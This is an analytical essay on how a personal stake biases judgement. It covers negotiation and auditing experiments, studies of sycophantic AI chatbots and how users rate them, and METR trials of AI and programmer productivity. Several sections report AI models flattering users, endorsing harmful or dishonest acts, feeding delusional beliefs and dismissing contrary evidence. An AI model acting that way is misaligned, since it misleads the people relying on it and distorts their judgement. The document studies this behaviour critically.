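In the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) told some participants that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs before bargaining. The gap between the two sides' guesses at the award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. With about 25 pairs in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. In the later simulation with students as lawyers, the same exercise reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in judgements of what was fair. Listing weaknesses may help most when the question has a definite answer.

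Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) tested a different exercise, self-distancing. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, people imagined that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. They reasoned more wisely about the friend's trouble, by which the researchers meant they were more willing to admit what they didn't know, look for compromise and consider other points of view. The difference disappeared when participants thought about their own case from a distance, using "he" or "she" instead of "I". Older adults needed the exercise as much as younger ones did. Grossmann and colleagues (2021) later found that keeping a diary in the third person for a month also improved people's reasoning about their own conflicts. This supports the original finding, though it comes from the same research group.

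These studies measured how people reasoned, not whether they reached the right answer. A manager who writes about her choice of software in the third person might produce a more balanced memo and still overrate the software just as much. Self-distancing takes so little effort that it is worth trying, but there is much less evidence that it counteracts the bias from having a stake than there is for listing weaknesses.

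Many institutions rely instead on making the judge disclose the conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who could study it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the guesser would be told how they were paid. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were higher and less accurate than those of guessers who weren't told.

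Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect guessers to discount what they say, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Guessers know that the advice is biased but not by how much.

Disclosure did help in some later experiments. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could also punish advisers who misled them. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more declined it if they would have to disclose it. So disclosure is more useful for deterring people from taking on a conflict than for correcting the judgement of someone who already has one.

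### When each side thinks the neutral party is hostile

Parties who can't correct themselves may not agree on a neutral judge to decide for them. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Pro-Israeli students recalled 57% of the references to Israel as unfavourable, compared with 26% for pro-Arab students. Both groups expected the reports to turn a neutral viewer against their side.

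This hostile media effect is among the better-established findings here. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim (2011) combined 34 studies of it and found a moderate average effect. A company's complaint that an evaluator is hostile is therefore very weak evidence by itself, since the company would probably feel the same about a fair evaluator. Criticism from both sides, which evaluators sometimes cite as proof of balance, is also weak evidence, because opposed partisans would both object even to a report that leaned slightly towards one of them.

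People with no stake in a judgement can still be influenced by their expectations. Autor describes an experiment by Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky (2003) in which volunteers questioned suspects about a mock theft. Some were told in advance that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that 20% were. This strongly affected whom they believed guilty after the interrogation. Observers who later listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference among observers could be chance, but it suggests how one person's expectation might influence people who never shared it. An outsider who starts out sure that an AI system is dangerous could misjudge it in a similar way, even with nothing to gain.

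### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the working conditions of real auditors for two years, whereas laboratory experiments last about an hour and involve small sums. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. Still, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost an estimated 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the figures.

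The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a small profit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
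4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no idea that anyone might check. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. Under the old system they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. This table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

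| Audit system | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits, and the reform cut this by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them at random. The reform therefore can't have worked only by attracting better auditors.

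About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those extreme readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations.

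The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Auditors would also still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were re-checked but not randomly assigned. The researchers warn that two years may be too short to see whether auditors and re-checkers would start to collude.

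Three differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the E-Settle experiments, where a large bias remained even when people were paid for accuracy. First, the Gujarat auditors were mostly not deceiving themselves. An auditor who reports a reading he never took knows he made it up, and he can stop when honesty pays better. Second, the auditors were measuring something with a definite value, which another team could check within days. The E-Settle agents had to value a company from a packet of papers, and they got no feedback on their estimates. Third, the auditors were assigned at random, so clients could no longer choose or dismiss them. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that incentives can cure a sincere bias in someone who still works for one side.

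### Applying the results to AI

People often acquire a stake in an AI system before they see much evidence about it. Many clinicians have used an AI scribe for months by the time their hospital asks them to rate it, so they are like the bargainers who knew their roles before they read the file. A clinician who studied the error rates before learning whether she would get a scribe would probably judge them more fairly. Judging whether a note is "good" is more like valuing E-Settle than measuring the concentration of particles in a chimney, so we should expect more bias in ratings of quality than in counts of wrong drug names.

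These experiments can't tell us how large the bias would be in judgements of an AI system. A gap of $7.8 million between two groups of agents can't be converted into points on a rating scale, and the agents' role pushed them in only one direction, while a clinician's stake in her AI scribe pushes her in both. The experiments on lawsuits and valuations also gave both sides identical information to isolate the effect of the stake, so they can't show whether a party's greater knowledge makes up for its bias, which is what someone choosing between a hospital's own staff and an outside evaluator needs to know.

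Gujarat's old system is a closer parallel to an AI developer choosing and paying its own evaluator, but its reform relied on conditions that are often missing in AI. The regulator had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. Auditors could practically be assigned at random because there were dozens of certified firms with similar skills. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace the model before anyone can repeat a test. The engineering colleges that re-checked the audits arrived at the factories unannounced and took their own samples, whereas someone re-checking an AI evaluation may need the developer's permission to see the version the first evaluator tested.

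## How users rate AI systems that agree with them

In the experiments on lawsuits and company valuations, both sides read the same documents, so a stake could only affect how people interpreted them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, however, gets an answer written for her, which may favour her side before she has judged anything. An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its user more than the facts support. When a system is sycophantic, both the user's wish to be right and the system's assurance that she is right can distort her rating of it.

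### How often AI models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human judges. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. It also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The verdict had gone against the writer in all 2,000 posts.

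The researchers measured how often an answer approved of what the user had done or planned to do, excluding answers that took no clear position. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The models approved of 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts and sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts.

The forum figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose only posts where the crowd had blamed the writer, so the human approval rate was 0% by design, and every disagreement with the crowd counted as siding with the user. A model that chose at random between blaming and not blaming the writer would have sided with the user 50% of the time. The advice requests are a better test because the human advisers could approve or disapprove.

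The crowd had no stake in these conflicts, but it heard only one side, so a reader can't know what the sister would have said. The missing side probably matters less for guilty verdicts than for innocent ones, because people usually describe their own quarrels in their own favor, and the writers judged guilty were judged so despite that advantage. Still, some of them may have been unusually hard on themselves.

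Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report a test that depends less on the crowd, using 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, found the narrator not at fault in both versions 25% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be strongly agreeable, the rate rose to 63%. Both verdicts can be right if neither person did anything wrong, but that can't explain the increase.

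### Rating an AI that takes your side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with American participants. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. The crowd had blamed the writer in each, but GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to use the crowd's arguments. In the second, 801 people read similar replies, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

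This table shows how people who got the sycophantic replies differed from those who got the critical ones:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, adviser labelled human or AI | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 15% higher | 9% higher |

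In the first and third experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more. They rated it 6% to 8% higher on capability and dependability, and 6% to 9% higher on traits such as truthfulness and integrity. They were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who got a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who got a critical one.

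In the second experiment, people who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a human had written it. But the reply changed their view of the conflict just as much. Users can therefore rate an AI system low and still be influenced by it, so low trust in a survey doesn't show that its mistakes won't mislead them.

In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants wrote a few sentences about the AI after talking with it or reading its reply. About 7% of those given the sycophantic version called it objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those given the critical version, a difference that could easily be chance. Taking the user's side doesn't seem to have made the AI look less fair. But the measure is crude because it counts only people who raised the subject unprompted, and over 90% didn't.

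### How much of the effect is distortion

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI distorts people's judgement. That is a reasonable conclusion from the experiments with imagined conflicts, if we accept the crowd's verdict on who was at fault. It is harder to defend for people's own conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones in which either side might have a case, and no outsider judged who was at fault.

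The critical chatbot in that experiment was also far from neutral. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. If the conflicts were ambiguous, a chatbot that condemned everyone gave bad advice to many people, and they were right to rate it lower. The experiment clearly shows that an AI's stance changes what people think of their own behaviour, but not which group ended up further from the truth.

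The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, later built a neutral chatbot by adding a step that removed approving language from each reply. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the original effect came from the condemning chatbot rather than the flattering one.

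The table doesn't show how having a stake in a conflict affects a user's rating. People have more at stake in their own conflict than in an imagined one, and the effects were smaller for their own conflicts. But the two experiments also differed in several other ways, any of which could have changed the results. People with a real conflict had a conversation instead of reading a single reply, and they had probably made up their minds about the conflict long before. The crowd had also given a clear verdict on the imagined conflicts.

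### Accuracy without approval

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its standing instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, and to stay respectful. Another persona was mildly sycophantic, and a third was strongly sycophantic. The default persona had no special instructions.

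They first ran the personas through published tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly disputes the model's answers to factual questions and argues for a wrong or different answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the gap came almost entirely from how easily they gave way.

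The default persona was also far from impartial about users' own work. When a user said they really liked an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, its feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that had a winner, compared with 65% for the objective persona. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess her own report may therefore get an assessment biased by her stake in it.

Two hundred people then discussed three political questions with one of the personas, including whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the AI on five-point scales:

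| Rating | Objective persona | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (default) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (default) |

The objective persona scored significantly lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default on trust. Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default may already be agreeable enough that users notice little improvement from extra sycophancy.

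Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for those with the default. An AI grader that wasn't told which persona had helped found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks, complaints about the wrong headphones and about noisy neighbours, were fairly easy, which left little room for better feedback to help.

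Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy-approval gap, but their study didn't test whether users can recognise accuracy. The accuracy figures come from factual questions with a simulated user, while the ratings come from real people who discussed policies on which there is no right answer and never saw the factual mistakes. Users may also have objected to the objective persona's manner. Its instructions changed both how often it disagreed and how warm it was, and the researchers say they can't separate the two.

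### Preferring and misjudging

A high rating can mean that a user enjoyed the conversation or that she believes the advice was sound. She can judge her own enjoyment, but she can be wrong about the advice. Most surveys don't ask clearly enough to separate the two. Cheng and colleagues asked about the "quality" of the reply, which could mean either. Their trust questions are closer to the second kind, since a user can be wrong about whether an adviser is truthful or capable.

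Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's preferences more directly. They had 500 people hold a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. One chatbot was sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and all three had the same instructions about tone. Each person then chose the one they would most like to continue with. If they had chosen at random, about a third would have picked the sycophantic chatbot, but 54.6% did.

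People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and they were less likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it gave the most objective advice. This looks much more like preference than misjudgement. But each person explained only their own choice, so we don't know how many of those who chose the sycophantic chatbot realised that another was more objective.

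In a separate experiment by the same team with 391 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than the neutral one for understanding, validation, and giving them confidence about what to do next. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives, which suggests that flattery doesn't improve people's opinion of everything about a chatbot.

Some users know that a chatbot tends to agree with them. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, includes participants who complained about a "yes man" and others who valued the affirmation, often because they had nobody comparable to talk to. It would be wrong to treat the second group's high ratings as mistakes.

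Users can still prefer an AI system because they misjudge its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it about every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small and self-reported, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. If it is real, users had no good way to notice it, because each tried only one chatbot.

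The evidence of misjudgement is better when people use AI to solve problems. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had novices work on technical tasks with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The novices' ratings of helpfulness and reliability suggested that most hadn't recognised the effect of sycophancy. In interviews, many said they had noticed a difference but attributed it to how they had phrased their questions or how much they knew about the subject. This differs slightly from the bias blind spot, since these users blamed themselves for a fault in the software, and a rating form would have recorded no complaint about it.

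Other users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who tested ChatGPT on things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing. Some posed as a different person and compared the answers, while others checked the answers against search results, books or rival chatbots. All of these methods require the user to have or find independent information, and people often consult a chatbot because they have none.

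### Misled without a stake

Sycophancy can also mislead a user who has no stake. Suppose a chatbot knows a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a user has to guess the rule from examples. The rule is "even numbers", but the user suspects "multiples of four". At first she thinks the two rules are equally likely, and she assumes the examples are a random sample of the numbers that fit the rule.

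A user might guess that a rule for picking numbers up to 100 is "multiples of four" when it is really "even numbers". A sycophantic chatbot gives her examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 20 and 44. If she assumes the examples were picked at random, each is twice as likely under her guess as under the true rule, because there are 25 multiples of four up to 100 and 50 even numbers. By Bayes' theorem, each example doubles her odds in favour of the wrong rule, so five examples multiply them by 32. In a fair sample of even numbers, half the examples would not be multiples of four, and any one of those would refute her guess. Her guess would survive five fair examples only once in 32 tries.

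Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but she mistakes examples chosen to suit her for a fair sample. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it with a similar puzzle, in which the rule was also even numbers. Of the people who got random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess.

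Nobody's money or self-image depended much on a rule about even numbers, so we can't assume that users overrate a sycophantic system out of vanity or self-interest. Some of them are drawing sensible conclusions from selected evidence. Trust can be reasonable in the same way. A person who already believes she was right has reason to think well of an adviser who agrees, since from her point of view it got the answer right.

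### Users and uninvolved readers on the same conversations

A direct test of whether users or uninvolved readers judge better would have both groups rate the same conversations, then compare their ratings with an independent standard. The studies closest to this design each lack one of its parts, so they can't settle the question.

Uninvolved readers can recognise sycophancy when it is strong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire by showing transcripts to a total of 877 people. The researchers had told the chatbot to flatter and agree with the user in some transcripts and to challenge the user in others. Readers scored the flattering chatbots as more sycophantic, both overall and on each part of the scale.

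Comparing this result with that of the novices in Bo and colleagues' study gives only weak evidence that outsiders see what users miss. The transcripts were about moral and personal matters, where flattery is easier to spot than in a technical answer. The readers also had a questionnaire that asked them directly about excessive flattery, and the original users never rated the conversations. Some of the sycophancy appealed to readers too. They tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, and they thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk, which is one of the three components of sycophancy on the scale.

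People who only read a conversation also rate it inconsistently. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had online workers rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers answered as if they were the person asking for a film. The reliability of a single worker's ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between conversations rather than differences between raters, was 0.30 for satisfaction and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed.

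Averaging helps, as it did in the error model of bias and noise. If one reader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With about five readers per conversation, this gives a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take about seven readers for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Even then, the readers could agree with one another and be wrong about how the original user felt. Müller and colleagues also found a strong halo effect, in which readers who liked a conversation tended to rate it highly on accuracy, trust and most other things. The 18 questions therefore yielded far fewer than 18 separate judgements.

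Users' ratings of their own conversations can change over time. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, annotators tried to predict how participants had rated their own conversations with an AI. One annotator turned out to have been the participant in one of the seven pilot conversations. Weeks later, this person reproduced about 80% of their own yes-or-no answers, compared with an average of 73% when predicting other people's. On choices between pairs, they did slightly worse on their own conversation than on the others. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that an outsider who fails to match a user's rating may be doing nearly as well as the user could on another day.

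*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) covers assessments of the same dialogues by users and outside annotators. However, the questions were about similarity of style, so neither group could be scored against a correct answer. Technical problems like the ones Bo and colleagues used would suit the full test better, because an expert could establish which advice was wrong before anyone rated it.

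### Ratings from live products

Companies with chatbots collect more user ratings than any experiment can, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in May that users in tests had seemed to like the update, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

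Having many more users than testers doesn't make the users' ratings more reliable on a question like this, because users who all enjoy agreement share a bias. The testers worked for the company that wanted to release the update, so they weren't outsiders. They may have done better because their job was to look for problems, and because they had tried earlier versions and could notice a change. The episode is therefore better evidence for using judges with a different task and more experience than for using judges without a stake.

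Even that conclusion needs some caution. We know about the testers' doubts because the release went badly. If testers have similar doubts about most updates, including ones that turn out fine, their warning was worth much less than it seems in hindsight. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.

Anthropic published a study in early 2026 of about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The company looked for conversations that could disempower users, for example by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users tended to approve of conversations with more potential to disempower them. This is a correlation, and users who rate conversations are not a random sample, but the finding fits the experiments. The study also includes people with real problems, whom researchers can't ethically assign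 to a chatbot that might make those problems worse.

Each company was reporting on its own product. Neither had an obvious reason to invent an unflattering finding, so both findings are more credible than favourable ones would be. But the companies still decided what to measure and how much to publish. OpenAI described the failure as a correctable mistake in its release process, which is a more comfortable explanation than a lasting conflict between pleasing users and informing them. Anthropic used its own models to classify the conversations.

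Independent researchers mostly have to rely on logs that users give them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined such logs and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. These logs show how extreme sycophancy can become, but they come from cases that went badly, so they can't show how common it is. They also don't include how users rated the messages when they received them, which a company would need to know before using approval as a measure of quality.

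User ratings also influence the next model, because developers use them in training. Cheng and colleagues warn that this may reward agreement, and that developers have little reason to prevent it if it keeps people coming back. A user who enjoys agreement and a company that profits when she returns are biased in the same direction, unlike the clinicians and coders in the error model, so combining their verdicts wouldn't cancel out their biases. Approval from people who disagree with one another, such as opposing political camps, is harder to win by flattery.

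## Staff estimates of AI's help compared with measured results

Claims about productivity are easier to check than ratings of a chatbot's advice about a quarrel, which mostly concern things that have no agreed answer. If a programmer says that AI saves her a fifth of her time, someone can time her on some tasks with AI and others without it. She may also have a stake in the claim, because she likes the tool, wants her employer to keep paying for it, or works for the company that makes it. Researchers compared such claims with measured times in early 2025, but doing so has since become much harder.

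### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

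Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result:

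| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and finishing the work barely changed their minds. Because there were so few of them, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the fifth of their time they thought they had saved.

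The 19% comes from a regression, because the coin happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the programmer's own guess of how long the task would take without AI. A β of 0.174 means 19% more time, since e^0.174 is about 1.19. Simply comparing the average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

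The programmers logged their own hours, so even the measured result relied on self-reports. Becker and colleagues checked these against screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the logs 24%. The programmers also forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest. So they knew how long a task had taken and roughly how hard it was, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe.

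A programmer who noticed that AI was slowing her down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led some programmers to use it too much. Some may also have accepted a slower pace because the work was easier. One said using AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Easier work could make AI a reasonable choice even if they misjudged how long the work took.

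The slowdown is out of date, since programmers now have much better tools than they had in early 2025. It was also never a general result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which programmers had to build a simple web server, and Becker and colleagues cite it as finding a 56% speed-up. The participants in Becker and colleagues' own study knew huge, old projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The more useful finding today is that skilled people could use a tool for many hours and still misjudge whether it saved them time.

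### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. By then many were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a programming task with little supervision. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that with AI the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

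The main problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they had chosen. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

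Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut her total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of more than half. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long each task took, because a programmer could give an agent one task and work on another while waiting. Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR had ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing people and tasks, and estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

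In the first trial, a programmer's attachment to AI could easily affect what she said about it, but could much less easily affect the hours she logged. In the second, it also affected whether she took part and gave METR hours to measure. The programmers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay away, so the measured gain was probably too low. A gap between high self-reports and a low trial result is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than it was in 2025, because their absence may explain part of the gap.

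Programmers who refused gave up paid work, so their refusals are good evidence that they value AI, and better evidence than a survey answer. The refusals are weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, because people in the first trial also wanted to keep a tool that had slowed them down. METR is considering other designs, but each has drawbacks. If METR set the tasks itself, nobody could hold any back, but the trial would no longer measure people's normal work. It could also ask each person to use AI for every task or for none, but even more people would probably refuse.

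### Speed and value

An employee who says that AI makes her three times as productive may mean something different by "productive" than her employer does. In a note from May, METR (2026) separates three measures: how much faster people do the tasks they would have done without AI, how much faster they do the tasks they do now that they have it, and how much more valuable their work becomes.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week analysing data. With AI the same analysis takes 32 hours, and she spends the other eight building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Her gains in speed are:

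- old tasks: 40 / 32 = 1.25
- new tasks: (40 + 80) / 40 = 3

Both figures are correct, and the gain in value lies between them, as METR argues it generally does. Suppose each hour of analysis by hand produces one unit of value. She could have produced ten more units by spending the eight spare hours on analysis with AI, so if she chose well, the dashboard is worth at least ten. But she never built one before AI, when it would have meant giving up 80 units of analysis, so it is presumably worth less than 80. The value of her output has therefore risen from 40 units to between 50 and 120, a factor of 1.25 to 3. If the dashboard is worth 16 units, the factor is 1.4.

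A large self-reported gain can therefore be honest and even accurate, yet matter little to an employer. The gap between 1.4 and 3 in the example comes from a shift towards work that AI has made quicker, not from bias. Some of that work wasn't worth doing before.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents estimated that their gain had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 times a year later.

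METR designed two of the value questions to be nearly equivalent. It asked people how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first should answer "half" to the second. The answers didn't match well, though the respondents' stake in AI was the same for both questions. So at least some of the error must come from how hard the questions are.

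Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, which would tend to make the survey's figures too high. The second trial's figures were too low because AI enthusiasts were missing from it.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR gives four possible explanations:

1. They know about the first trial, and this has made their estimates more accurate.
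2. They know about the first trial and have overcorrected.
3. Their work involves different tasks.
4. They are less able to switch to tasks where AI would help most.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, that would be encouraging, because learning about biases in general does little to help people see their own, but knowing about a specific error in similar work may have helped METR's staff. The staff also have an interest that METR doesn't list. METR is known for finding that people overestimate AI's help, so low estimates fit its reputation.

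METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could compare only two of these claims with public work, and it was confident that both were overstated. Two more seemed doubtful because they didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It didn't have enough information to interpret the other two claims. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, so they are weak evidence of whether a typical answer of 1.4 or 2 is too high.

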